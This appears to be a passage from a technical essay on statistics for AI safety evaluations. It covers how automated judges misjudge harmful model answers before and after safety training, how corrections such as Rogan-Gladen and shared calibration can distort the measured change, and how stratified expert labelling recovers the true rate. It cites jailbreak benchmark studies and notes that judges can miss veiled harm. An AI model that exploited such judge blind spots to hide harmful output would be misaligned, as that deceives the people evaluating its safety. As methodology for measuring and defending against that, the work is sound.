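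The fresh run of the old checkpoint must use the same settings as the new checkpoint's run. The developer should discard the original verdicts after using them to choose the prompts. A fresh run is useful on any test set because it also shows how much the measured rate varies by chance.

The control can't make up for the prompts that the selection left out. The judge cleared 695 of the old answers, 30 of which were harmful. If the training shifts harm towards answers that the judge tends to miss, some of it may appear on those 695 prompts, which this test doesn't include. Selecting by verdict also over-represents the kind of harm that the judge recognises in the old checkpoint's answers. In the version with blatant and veiled harm, the 305 selected prompts include all 240 that drew blatantly harmful answers but only half of the 60 that drew veiled ones.

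Choosing the prompts without the judge avoids both problems. The developer can select them by topic, or at random from a larger collection, before running either checkpoint. If random prompts would produce too little harm to measure, experts can pick prompts they expect to be difficult, or the developer can pick prompts on which experts labeled an unrelated model's responses as failures. A set of known failures is still useful for checking that particular faults are gone, as long as nobody presents the harm rate on that set as the model's overall harm rate.

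## Measured differences in judge accuracy between related models

To measure how far a judge's accuracy shifts, researchers would need expert labels on one model's answers from before and after safety training, so they could calculate the judge's error rates separately for each checkpoint. A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that did this for harmful answers, though several did part of it. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model before and after safety training, but only AI judges read the answers. Other studies have human labels, but for unrelated models or for several models mixed together.

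| Study | Models compared | Who checked the judge | Error rates for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues, two judges | 25 open models, four of them from one Mistral model | A second AI judge | No |
| Beyer and colleagues, o1 and Claude | Models from two companies | People | Only limits on them |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Four open models | People, who read flagged answers only | Accuracy on flagged answers |
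| *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* | A model with a defence, and a baseline | People | False positives only |
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | Models from several training methods | People, on 200 answers | No, all models pooled |
| Shen and colleagues | One model before and after training | A second AI judge | No |

### Two judges on 25 models

In the largest comparison, Beyer and colleagues ran ten automated attacks against 25 open models, using 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, and collected 5,269,564 answers. They scored every answer with two common judges, the HarmBench classifier and a smaller model trained for the StrongREJECT benchmark.

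The StrongREJECT judge consistently counted fewer successful attacks, as the group expected, because its definition of success is stricter. But the gap between the two judges varied, reaching 24 percentage points on some models and 25 points on some attacks.

The group singled out four models derived from Mistral 7B: Mistral 7B v0.3, a Mistral model with circuit breakers, the chat model Zephyr, and Zephyr R2D2, which was trained against automated attacks. These form two pairs of an ordinary model and a hardened relative, the study's closest equivalent to an old and a new checkpoint. The gap between the judges varied considerably among the four models, and the group attributes this to model-specific bias in the judges.

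The varying gap is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because it would also vary if neither judge's error rates changed. Subtracting one judge's measured-rate formula from the other's gives

> gap = difference in false positive rates + difference in J × true rate

Unless the two judges have the same J, the gap between the harm rates they measure changes with the true harm rate. For example, with the error rates given earlier from *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, if 60% of a model's answers are harmful, the HarmBench classifier and Phi-3.5-mini would label 65% and 44% of them harmful, a gap of about 20 points. If 5% of the answers are harmful, the judges would label 20% and 16% harmful, a gap of about 4 points.

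Hardened models usually produce less harm, so two unchanged judges with these error rates would disagree less about them. The study's results fit that pattern. Its chart of all 25 models appears to be ordered from the smallest gap to the largest, and the seven models with extra robustness training come first.

Beyer and colleagues also point out that when two judges disagree on an answer, at least one of them must disagree with the human verdict. But this doesn't show that either judge is wrong more often on one model's answers than on another's, which is what would distort a comparison.

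The study's way of counting successes also complicates the comparison. An attack succeeds on a request if the judges score any of its attempts as a success, so false positives accumulate. Suppose none of a model's answers are harmful, the judge wrongly flags 0.3% of them, and its errors are independent. After 250 attempts per request, it will have flagged at least one answer for 53% of the requests. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the figure is 22%. A change in the judge too small to notice in an ordinary test can therefore more than halve the measured success rate. A developer who tests both checkpoints with repeated attempts should also report the share of individual answers flagged.

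### Human labels on unrelated models

The comparison of o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet includes human verdicts, which the larger study lacks. The automated judge flagged 12.5% of o1's answers and 21.1% of Claude's, while people found 8% of o1's and 10% of Claude's harmful.

These figures imply a minimum false positive rate for the judge on each model, assuming that people and the judge rated the same 313 answers from that model. For Claude, the judge flagged about 66 answers, but people found only about 31 harmful ones. The judge therefore wrongly flagged at least 35 of the 282 harmless answers, or 12%. For o1, the judge flagged about 39 answers and people found about 25 harmful ones, so it wrongly flagged at least 14 of the 288 harmless answers, or 5%.

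If the judge had the same false positive rate for both models, that rate was about 13%, and the judge caught at most about 3 of o1's 25 harmful answers but at least 28 of Claude's 31. So the judge's false positive rate or its sensitivity differed between the models. If the judge caught all the harmful answers, the difference between 14 false positives and 35 would arise by chance about one time in a thousand.

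If safety training lowered a judge's false positive rate from 12% to 5% while the true share of harmful answers stayed at 10%, the measured rate of harmful answers would fall by about 6 points. That is more than the 5.5-point drop in Latif and colleagues' VibeThinker test. But o1 and Claude come from different companies, and two checkpoints of one model probably differ less. The automated counts are also estimates from a chart.

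*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) has far more human labels. The researchers put 100 HarmBench requests to Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B, directly and through four kinds of attack. People rated the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or higher as harmful. They tested four judges on 2,746 of these answers, choosing equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and attack. On average, the judges did little better than chance.

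Judge accuracy varied with the model that wrote the answers. On answers to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B. When half the answers are harmful, accuracy equals (1 + J) ÷ 2, so these figures correspond to a J of −0.10 and 0.16. The 2,746 answers average about 137 per combination, and at that sample size a 13-point difference is only about two standard errors. Because the study compared many combinations, chance could explain some of the largest differences. Averaged over judges and attacks, smaller models' answers were only slightly harder to judge.

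The near-chance accuracy doesn't apply to an ordinary safety test, because people labelled only answers that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged. Every harmless answer in the data is therefore one that StrongREJECT flagged wrongly. Suppose a test has 1,000 harmless answers and StrongREJECT wrongly flags 50. A second judge wrongly flags 30 of those 50 and 20 of the other 950. Its false positive rate is 5% on all 1,000 harmless answers but 60% on the 50 labelled ones.

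The labelling instructions also account for some of the disagreement. People labelled an answer harmful if it showed an intention to comply, even if its instructions would not work. A judge that looks for specific, usable detail would be marked wrong on some of these answers because it applies a different definition of harmful.

The paper's abstract reports 6,642 labels, which matches the sum of the two labelling batches, but its introduction reports 6,442. The paper also reports 1,437 harmful answers (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), so the percentages are swapped. The harmful share was probably 22%, since the paper also says there were fewer answers at higher harm ratings. The judges' average accuracy is 57% in the text but 53% in a caption. These inconsistencies don't change the overall finding, but a reader who relied on the 78% figure would think the first judge's flags were mostly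 right when they were mostly wrong.

To correct for false positives, the researchers multiply the measured rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that people found harmful. This would not help in the running example. The old checkpoint's precision is 270 out of 305 and the new one's is 120 out of 160, so the corrected rates are 27% and 12%. The corrected drop is 15 points, which is further from the real 10 points than the uncorrected 14.5. This happens because the correction removes false positives but doesn't add back the harmful answers the judge missed.

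### Safety-trained models and their baselines

The human check closest to a before-and-after test concerns circuit breakers, a defence meant to make models safer. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which Beyer and colleagues cite, the false positive rates were 43% for a model with this defence and 6% for Llama 3 8B. This difference is much larger than the one between o1 and Claude.

The error also runs in the opposite direction from the running example, so a developer who relied on the judge could reject a defence that works. The effect is probably smaller for most safety training, because circuit breakers can garble a model's output and ordinary refusal training usually does not. The finding also covers only false positives, and harm that the judge misses could push the result the other way. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test any defences, but it predicts that circuit breakers will make judges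 less accurate.

The human check in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* found 13 harmful answers among 100 that the judge had cleared. The check pooled answers from different training methods, so it can't show whether the judge's sensitivity was the same for each method.

If 13% of cleared answers were harmful for every model, the judge's sensitivity would be about 88% for a model with a measured harm rate of 50%, but only 46% for one with a measured rate of 10%. If the sensitivity were instead 88% for both models, only about 1.5% of the second model's cleared answers would be harmful. The pooled labels fit both possibilities. Sorting the same 200 answers by training method would have given some indication of which was right, though each group would have been small.

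The earlier experiments by Yuan and colleagues and Wen and colleagues compared versions of one model more directly, but neither group measured an AI judge's errors on harmful answers.

Beyer and colleagues consider the objection that machine learning has progressed quickly despite flawed metrics, and that improvements developed on one dataset often hold up on others. This is some reason to trust a judge's ranking of two very different methods, but a weaker reason to trust the size of a measured drop, particularly when the training may have changed the judge's accuracy.

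### Disagreement between judges as a warning sign

Because expert labels are expensive, developers may want to use a second AI judge to look for a shift in the first judge's accuracy. Shen and colleagues did something similar after training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on 1,000 examples that explain how a harmful request disguises its purpose and then refuse it. As scored by Llama Guard, the average attack success rate on four benchmarks fell from 66.7% to 6.7%. A second AI judge then reviewed 252 pairs of answers that Llama Guard had scored as unsafe before training and safe after it, and agreed with Llama Guard on 146 pairs (58%).

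Most of the disagreement was over the old answers, which the second judge labelled unsafe less often. If the second judge was right, Llama Guard overestimated the harm before training and therefore the improvement. If Llama Guard was right, the second judge missed harm. The way the pairs were selected also makes this kind of disagreement more likely, because a harmless old answer that Llama Guard wrongly flagged would be among the 252 pairs if Llama Guard cleared the new answer. Even a judge with the same error rates at both checkpoints would therefore produce some improvements that a second judge did not confirm.

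A better test compares how the two judges' measured rates change over several checkpoints. If both judges' error rates are fixed, each measured rate is a linear function of the true rate, so the ratio between the changes in the two measured rates always equals the ratio of the judges' Js. In the example below, judge A is the judge from the running example and loses sensitivity only at the last step. Judge B has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.02 throughout.

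| Checkpoint | True harm rate | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 30% | 30.5% | 25.4% |
| Middle | 25% | 26.3% | 21.5% |
| New | 20% | 16.0% | 17.6% |

Between the first two checkpoints, judge A's rate falls by 4.3 points and judge B's by 3.9. Between the last two, judge A's falls by 10.3 points and judge B's again by 3.9. Fixed error rates can't produce both results, so at least one judge's error rates must have changed.

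The figures would look the same if judge A had stayed accurate, the true rate had fallen to 12.9%, and judge B's false positive rate had risen from 2% to about 8%. The developer would need expert labels to tell which explanation is right.

With only an old and a new checkpoint, there is one change to compare, so the test usually can't rule anything out. The exception is when one judge's rate rises and the other's falls, which can't happen if both judges have fixed error rates and a positive J. Small differences can also be due to chance. With 1,000 answers per checkpoint, a measured rate of 25% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a change of a few points isn't enough to show a shift.

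Passing the test does not rule out a shift, because both judges may make the same new mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* scored agreement among judges from 0, when they split evenly, to 1, when all give the same verdict. With four judges, a three-to-one split scores 0.19. For several of the harmful requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with people.

The researchers also checked whether judges make mistakes on the same answers by testing one judge on answers that all the others had got wrong. Accuracy was as low as 17%, compared with a little over half on the full balanced set. If the judges' errors had been independent, accuracy would have been about the same on both sets. Averaging several judges' scores did not produce a clear correlation with the human ratings either.

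The paper proposes testing only on requests where judges are more reliable. Keeping the 41 of 100 requests that were easiest to judge raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%. This may work for comparing attacks, but it is risky for measuring safety training, because the discarded requests, whose answers are hardest to judge, may account for much of the harm that remains after training.

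## Why one set of expert labels cannot correct both checkpoints

Comparison with a second judge can suggest that the first judge's accuracy has shifted but can't confirm it, so a careful developer eventually has to pay experts to label answers. The cheapest plan, called shared calibration, is to label answers from one checkpoint, estimate the judge's error rates from them, and use those rates to correct the measured harm rates of both checkpoints. This works if the judge's error rates are the same at both checkpoints. If they differ, the corrected harm rates can be further from the truth than the uncorrected ones.

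### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease, and they gave the adjustment. It is the measured-rate formula solved for the true rate:

> true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) ÷ J

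The subtraction removes the flags that the judge would raise if no answer were harmful. The division undoes the shrinkage caused by a J below 1. For the old checkpoint in the running example, (30.5% − 5%) ÷ 0.85 gives the true rate of 30%.

As in the Andorran antibody survey, the result is only as precise as the error rates used to compute it. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. With error rates from an earlier study of the same rapid test, the corrected HIV rate is 2.4%. But that study included only 32 uninfected people, and one more false positive among them would have made the corrected rate negative.

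### When old error rates can be reused

Lee and colleagues recommend this correction for AI judges partly because it works even when the labelled answers and the answers under test have different true rates. It requires that the chance of each verdict depend only on whether the answer is truly positive, and be the same in both sets. In a before-and-after test, the amount of harm may therefore change, but the judge's sensitivity and specificity must stay the same. If the judge in the running example had kept its sensitivity of 0.90, it would have flagged 220 of the new answers, and the correction would have given the true rate, (22% − 5%) ÷ 0.85 = 20%.

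Other corrections, including the precision correction in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, fail even when the judge is stable. Precision depends on how common harm is, so with the stable judge just described, it would fall from 89% to 82% only because the new checkpoint is less harmful. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with fixed error rates, 200 labelled answers and 1,000 test answers, and varied the true rate among the labelled answers from 25% to 75% while the test rate stayed at 50%. Three other ways of using the labels gave biased results whenever the two rates differed, but the Rogan-Gladen correction did not. Because the simulation held the judge's error rates fixed, it can't show whether real judges' error rates stay fixed.

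Lee and colleagues justify the condition by noting that evaluators usually run the same judge with the same prompt on both sets. This is also the argument for freezing the judge, and it has the same gap, because the answers can still differ between the sets. They acknowledge that the condition may fail if answer length, style or prompt type affects the judge differently in the two sets.

They suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group, and then combining the results. This helps if the condition holds within each group and the labelled answers include enough from each. The second requirement is hard to meet after safety training. If 2% of the old checkpoint's answers open with a refusal sentence and experts label 1,000 of them, only about 20 labelled answers will have that opening, and perhaps six of those will be harmful. Six answers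 are too few to estimate reliably how often the judge misses harm in answers that open with a refusal.

Epidemiologists follow a stricter rule when they compare groups. Edwards and colleagues estimate sensitivity and specificity separately in each group, and use overall figures only when they assume the error rates are the same across groups.

### What old error rates do to the new checkpoint

Suppose the developer labels only old answers and corrects the new checkpoint with the old error rates:

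> corrected new rate = (new measured rate − old false positive rate) ÷ old J

The new measured rate is really the new false positive rate plus the new J times the new true rate. Substituting that and subtracting the new true rate leaves the error:

> error = (change in false positive rate + new true rate × change in J) ÷ old J

J is sensitivity minus the false positive rate, so this becomes

> error = (new true rate × change in sensitivity + (1 − new true rate) × change in false positive rate) ÷ old J

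Fiedler derives the equivalent formula for judges of correctness. In the running example, the judge loses 30 points of sensitivity and the new true rate is 20%, so the numerator is −6 points and the error is −6 ÷ 0.85, or −7.1 points. This error lowers the estimate from 20% to the 12.9% found earlier by assuming that the judge was as accurate on the new answers as on the old ones. The corrected drop of 17.1 points is further from the real drop of 10 points than the uncorrected 14.5.

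The same false positive rate appears in both corrected rates, so it cancels when the developer subtracts one from the other, and the corrected drop is the measured drop divided by J. Since J is below 1 for any imperfect judge, shared calibration always enlarges the measured change. That helps when the measured change is too small, but increases the error when it is already too large or points the wrong way. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, on the four cases used earlier to split a measured drop.

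| Case | Real change | Measured change | Change after shared calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | −10 | −14.5 | −17.1 |
| No improvement | 0 | −9.0 | −10.6 |
| Hidden improvement | −25 | −7.0 | −8.2 |
| Reversal | −10 | +3.5 | +4.1 |

Labelling the new checkpoint instead doesn't solve the problem. J is 0.55 on that checkpoint, so the corrected drop would be 14.5 ÷ 0.55, or 26.4 points. A different estimator won't solve it either, because Fiedler shows that any method that estimates the difference between two models from verdicts and one shared set of error rates must divide by J. PPI++ normally uses labels from the model under test, and it becomes the Rogan-Gladen correction when the labels come from another model.

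A confidence interval does not reveal this bias, because it accounts only for random sampling error. Suppose experts label another 1,000 old answers to estimate the error rates. If the two checkpoints' answers are independent, Fiedler's variance formula gives an interval of about 12.7 to 21.4 points for the corrected drop, which excludes the true drop of 10 points.

Sometimes the correction produces a visible warning. Suppose training lowers the true rate to 2%, and stock refusals lower the judge's false positive rate from 5% to 1%, with sensitivity still at 0.90. The measured rate is 2.8%, and the old error rates give a corrected rate of −2.6%. Edwards and colleagues point out that impossible results like this can arise when the validation data don't fit the sample under study. But the code that Lee and colleagues published replaces any negative rate with zero, so a developer who used it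 would get an estimate of no harmful answers. The developer should check the corrected rate before it is replaced. A slightly negative value can be due to chance, but a clearly negative one means that the old error rates don't apply.

### A test on exam questions

Fiedler first tested shared calibration in simulations of two models whose true accuracy differed by 5 points. The judge's J was 0.3 for one model, and Fiedler gradually raised it for the other. By the time the gap in J reached 0.3, the shared correction had a larger error than the raw verdicts, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++, with labels from each model's own answers, gave intervals that contained the true difference about 95% of the time. The Rogan-Gladen correction with separate labels for each model removed much of the bias but gave wide intervals.

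He then used real answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to MMLU-Pro, a collection of hard multiple-choice exam questions. The judges were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. Each judge saw a question and a model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. The answer key supplied the true labels. A third of the questions served as the labelled set and the rest as the test set. For shared calibration, Fiedler estimated each judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models, as a developer might when comparing a new model with one whose answers it has already labelled.

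The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The last column is the judge's J on Gemma's answers minus its J on Qwen's.

| Subject | True difference | Raw verdicts | Shared calibration | Each model's own labels, Rogan-Gladen | Each model's own labels, PPI++ | Difference in J (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 | −0.289 (−0.456 to −0.125) |
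| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 | −0.119 (−0.253 to 0.016) |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 | −0.104 (−0.245 to 0.038) |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 | −0.042 (−0.152 to 0.071) |

Biology was the worst case. Gemma was the better model, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind Qwen, and shared calibration put it 33.0 points behind, with an interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points. This happened because the judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. With correct answers as the positive class, the error formula predicts that using Qwen's rates to correct Gemma's accuracy would understate it by about 46 points. The actual error was 52 points, since the corrected accuracy was 24.4% and the true accuracy was 76.6%.

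Labels from each model's own answers did better but didn't fully solve the problem. The judge's J on Gemma's biology answers was only 0.09, and the Rogan-Gladen correction divides by J, so its interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. Only PPI++ got the sign right, but its estimate of +14.9 was three times too large, and its interval just missed the true value. With such a weak judge, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions. There were at most 239 of these per model, so chance may explain some of the overshoot.

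In law, the raw verdicts gave almost exactly the right difference in accuracy between the two models, but by luck. The judge overestimated both models' accuracy by about the same amount, at about 70% instead of a little over 30%, so the errors cancelled. Shared calibration was further from the truth than the raw verdicts in all eight comparisons, which covered four subjects and two judges.

Shared calibration would probably work better in safety testing than it did in Fiedler's experiment. Fiedler chose two models with similar accuracy, so there was little real difference for the correction to restore, whereas safety training can produce a large one. The judges were also weak, with a J between 0.09 and 0.67. Dividing by a J of 0.85 enlarges an error by less than a fifth, while dividing by 0.38 more than doubles it. The experiment also measured exam accuracy for models from two different companies,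 not harm at two checkpoints of one model. It shows that shared calibration can fail badly on real answers, but not how badly it fails after safety training.

### Why a pooled table hides the problem

Many papers validate their judge with one table that combines expert labels from every model tested. In the running example, suppose experts labelled all 2,000 answers. They would find 500 harmful answers, of which the judge flagged 390, and 1,500 harmless ones, of which it cleared 1,425. The pooled sensitivity is 0.78 and the pooled specificity is 0.95, so the judge looks fairly good. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.78 at both checkpoints would produce the same table.

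The pooled error rates are correct on average but wrong for each checkpoint, so checking them against the overall harm rate doesn't reveal the problem. Across both checkpoints the judge flagged 23.25% of answers, and (23.25% − 5%) ÷ 0.73 gives 25%, the correct overall harm rate. Applied to each checkpoint separately, the same error rates give harm rates of 34.9% for the old checkpoint and 15.1% for the new one. The corrected drop is 19.9 points, twice the real one.

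*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus on harmful requests in English and Hausa, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Two experts labelled 270 of the answers, and a single table combines the results for all three models. The judge agreed with the experts on 86.7% of these answers. The table gives a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, but these are shares of all 270 answers. The published precision of 94.4% implies about 194 harmful answers and 76 harmless ones, so by the usual definitions the judge missed about 13% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. A developer who put 3.7% into the Rogan-Gladen formula would subtract far too little for false positives.

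A second check suggested that the judge's accuracy might vary by model. In a random sample of 150 answers, GPT-4o and the main judge both rated 40% of Claude's answers safe. GPT-4o rated 18% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers safe, and the main judge rated 26% safe. Said and Sani conclude that the judge favours a model from its own family. If the sample had 50 answers per model, though, the 8-point gap is four answers, which could easily be chance.

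### When a small sample finds no difference

Fiedler wants evaluators to report the judge's sensitivity and specificity, J for each model, and the difference in J between models, all with confidence intervals. They should also state whether the models shared a set of labels and how large it was, and weaken their claims if J is low or differs between models. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends using J to choose a judge, but a high J on one checkpoint does not guarantee a high J on another.

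These diagnostics can show that sharing is unsafe more easily than they can show that it is safe. In the table above, the interval for the difference in J includes zero for three of the four subjects, but shared calibration still turned a tie in mathematics into a confident 8.9-point deficit for Gemma. In engineering, J differed by only 0.10, partly because the judge was 16 points worse at rejecting Gemma's wrong answers than Qwen's (the interval excluded zero) but 5.5 points better at accepting Gemma's correct ones.

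A small set of expert labels can miss a large change in the judge's accuracy. If experts label a random 100 answers from each checkpoint in the running example, they will find about 30 harmful old answers and 20 harmful new ones. Even if the judge's sensitivity fell by 30 points, the 95% interval for the difference in J would include zero about one time in three. With a 15-point loss, it would include zero about three times in four, and correcting with the old error rates would still turn a real 10-point drop in the harmful-answer rate into a corrected drop of 13.5 points.

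Much smaller gaps can distort a comparison too. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulates a test whose sensitivity is 97.5% in one group and 92.5% in the other. The estimated odds ratio was typically 9% too high or 4% too low, depending on which group had the higher sensitivity.

Researchers often have too few labels to detect such gaps. In *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, diagnosis codes identified 74% of White patients with hepatitis C and 93% of non-White patients with the disease. The interval for the 74% figure is 71% to 77%, but only because the demonstration enlarged the validation sample 100-fold to fill every cell of the table. With the original sample size, the interval would be about ten times as wide, and the 19-point gap would be hard to distinguish from chance.

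Safety training gives a developer reason to expect the judge's error rates to differ between the two checkpoints, which weakens the case for combining their expert labels. *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* advises combining validation samples from different groups when their error rates look similar, because a larger sample gives more precise estimates. That is reasonable when there is independent reason to expect the rates to match, as when the same laboratory test is used on similar patients.

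A better test is to decide how large an error is acceptable and check whether the intervals rule out anything larger. With a new true rate of 20% and an old J of 0.85, keeping the error within 2 points allows sensitivity alone to change by at most 8.5 points, or the false positive rate alone by at most 2.1 points. An interval for the change in sensitivity that runs from −20 to +10 points includes zero but fails this test.

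Passing the check takes a lot of labels. In the running example, detecting a 15-point loss of sensitivity four times out of five would take nearly 500 expert labels per checkpoint, and ruling out a loss of 8.5 points would take more. But with 500 labels on randomly chosen new answers, the developer could measure the new true rate to within about 3.5 points without using the judge. Fiedler notes that the need to check each model cancels part of the saving from shared calibration. He suggests that developers can share labels in later evaluations once they have shown that a judge is stable across a particular set of models. Each further round of safety training produces a checkpoint outside that set, so the developer would have to check again.

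## Expert labels from each checkpoint

A developer who must label the new checkpoint's answers anyway can use those labels to measure harm directly, without assuming that the judge's accuracy carries over. The judge is still useful, because its verdicts show where most of the harm is, so experts can read a few hundred answers instead of all 2,000. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run both checkpoints on the same prompts with the same settings, and have the frozen judge mark every answer.
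2. Sort the answers into four groups, by checkpoint and by verdict, and record the size of each group.
3. Draw a random sample from each group, with the sample sizes fixed in advance.
4. Have experts label the sampled answers.
5. For each checkpoint, weight the harmful share in each sample by the size of its group.

The last step uses this formula:

> true rate = flagged share × harmful share among flagged + cleared share × harmful share among cleared

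The running example has these four groups:

| | Old, flagged | Old, cleared | New, flagged | New, cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 305 | 695 | 160 | 840 |
| Harmful answers | 270 | 30 | 120 | 80 |
| Harmful share | 88.5% | 4.3% | 75.0% | 9.5% |

For the old checkpoint, the flagged answers contribute 0.305 × 88.5% = 27 points and the cleared answers contribute 0.695 × 4.3% = 3 points, for a true rate of 30%. For the new checkpoint, the flagged answers contribute 12 points and the cleared answers 8, for a true rate of 20%. The formula recovers the real drop of 10 points even though the judge's sensitivity fell from 0.90 to 0.60.

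*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) calls this estimate the stratified human mean. On average it equals the true rate whatever the judge's error rates are, because each random sample gives an unbiased estimate for its group and the developer knows the group sizes exactly. An inaccurate judge only makes the estimate less precise.

The weighting is essential. Suppose the experts label 100 answers from each group and the developer pools the labels without weighting them. About 46% of the old checkpoint's labelled answers would be harmful and 42% of the new one's, so the drop would look like 4 points. The judge's sensitivity on the pooled labels would be 0.95 for the old checkpoint and 0.89 for the new one, which hides most of the loss in sensitivity. Flagged answers are 16% of the new checkpoint's answers but half of its labelled ones, so pooling gives too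 much weight to the harm that the judge caught.

### How precise the estimate is

Liu and colleagues give the exact error of the estimate when experts sample from a fixed set of answers. Each group adds this amount to the variance, which is the square of the standard error:

> (group's share of answers)² × variance of the labels in the group × (1 ÷ number labelled − 1 ÷ group size)

The variance of the labels is close to p × (1 − p), where p is the harmful share of the group. It is largest when half of the group is harmful and zero when all or none of it is. The last bracket is zero if experts label the whole group.

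With 100 labels in each group, the standard error of the drop is 2.8 points, mostly because of one group, so a typical 95% interval runs from about 4.5 to 15.5 points.

| Group | Standard error from this group alone | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Old, flagged | 0.8 points | 8% |
| Old, cleared | 1.3 points | 22% |
| New, flagged | 0.4 points | 2% |
| New, cleared | 2.3 points | 68% |

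The new checkpoint's cleared answers affect the estimated rate most because there are so many of them and the judge misses so much harm among them. If the experts find one more harmful answer among the 100 cleared ones, the estimated rate rises by 0.84 points, compared with 0.16 points for one more among the 100 flagged answers.

The interval assumes the 1,000 prompts are the whole population, so it describes the drop on those prompts only. If the developer generalises to other prompts of the same kind, the standard error rises to about 3.4 points, assuming the two checkpoints' answers to the same prompt are unrelated.

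### Where to spend the labels

The variance formula also gives the best division of a fixed number of labels, called Neyman allocation, in which each group gets labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. The table compares four ways of dividing 400 labels in the running example.

| Division of 400 labels | Old, flagged | Old, cleared | New, flagged | New, cleared | Standard error of the drop |
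|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers, verdicts ignored | 200 from both groups | | 200 from both groups | | 3.85 points |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.81 points |
| In proportion to group size | 61 | 139 | 32 | 168 | 2.55 points |
| Neyman allocation | 70 | 102 | 50 | 178 | 2.46 points |

Moving labels to the new checkpoint's cleared answers narrows the interval to about 5 to 15 points. If each group received the same number of labels, the developer would need almost 500 labels for the same precision. Sampling in proportion to group size achieves most of this improvement and requires no guess about how much harm each group contains. For an interval of plus or minus 3 points, even the best division of labels would need about 800, or two-fifths of all the answers.

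The best division of labels between groups depends on the harmful shares, which the developer doesn't know in advance. One solution is to run a pilot. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) labels 10 answers per group, estimates how much the labels vary in each, and divides the remaining labels accordingly. It adds half a success and half a failure to each pilot count, so that a group with no variation in its pilot still gets some of the remaining labels.

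More than a third of the time, a pilot of 10 would find no harm among the new checkpoint's cleared answers. Without the adjustment, the developer would then conclude that the group needs no further labels. With it, and typical pilot results in the other groups, the group would get about 140 of the 400 labels, compared with about 180 if the pilot had found one harmful answer.

The pilot also complicates the confidence interval, because its labels help decide which answers the experts label next and are then included in the estimate. Liu and colleagues tested pilots on 19 question-answering systems with 1,000 answers each, where people had already checked whether the cited evidence supported each answer. They hid the human labels and revealed only those that each method requested. The 95% intervals that pooled pilot and later labels contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. A developer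 who uses a pilot should therefore treat the usual interval as somewhat too narrow.

Another option is to assign fewer labels to answers on which the judge seems confident. Liu and colleagues also tried this, and it reduced the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, by as much as half, but raised it by 72% for one system. That system's highest-scoring group had scores near 1, so the method cut its labels from 25 to five, but people rejected 23% of the answers in it. The same failure could occur in a safety test if the judge confidently clears the new checkpoint's veiled harmful answers, because the method would then assign fewer expert labels to them.

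*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that dividing human reviews unequally between groups saves the most reviews when the AI judge predicts human ratings well in some groups and badly in others. In the running example, the judge's verdicts account for about 72% of the variance in the expert labels at the old checkpoint but only 36% at the new one. The best division therefore gives 228 of the 400 labels to the new checkpoint, even though that checkpoint produces less harm.

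Another problem is that when the harm rate is very low, a sample of cleared answers may contain no harmful ones even though the judge missed some. Suppose 40 of the new checkpoint's 1,000 answers are harmful, and the judge catches 24 of them and wrongly flags 10 harmless ones. The other 16 harmful answers are among the 966 it cleared, and a random sample of 100 of those would contain none of the 16 about one time in six. The standard formula would then give zero uncertainty for the cleared answers. An exact interval for zero out of 100 runs up to 3.6%, so the judge could be missing harm in about 3.5% of all the checkpoint's answers, nearly as much as the true total of 4%. The developer should report that upper limit instead of a missed-harm rate of zero.

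### Why labelling only flagged answers fails

Experts need to label cleared answers as well as flagged ones, even though most cleared answers are harmless. Checking only the flagged answers and removing the false positives gives the same result as the precision correction described earlier. In the running example, the drop comes out at 15 points (27% to 12%), no better than the raw 14.5.

Labeling more flagged answers doesn't help. If the developer used all 400 labels on flagged answers, the experts could read all 160 from the new checkpoint and 240 of the 305 from the old one. The standard error would be about 0.3 points, and the interval would be narrow, from roughly 14.4 to 15.6, but well away from the real drop of 10.

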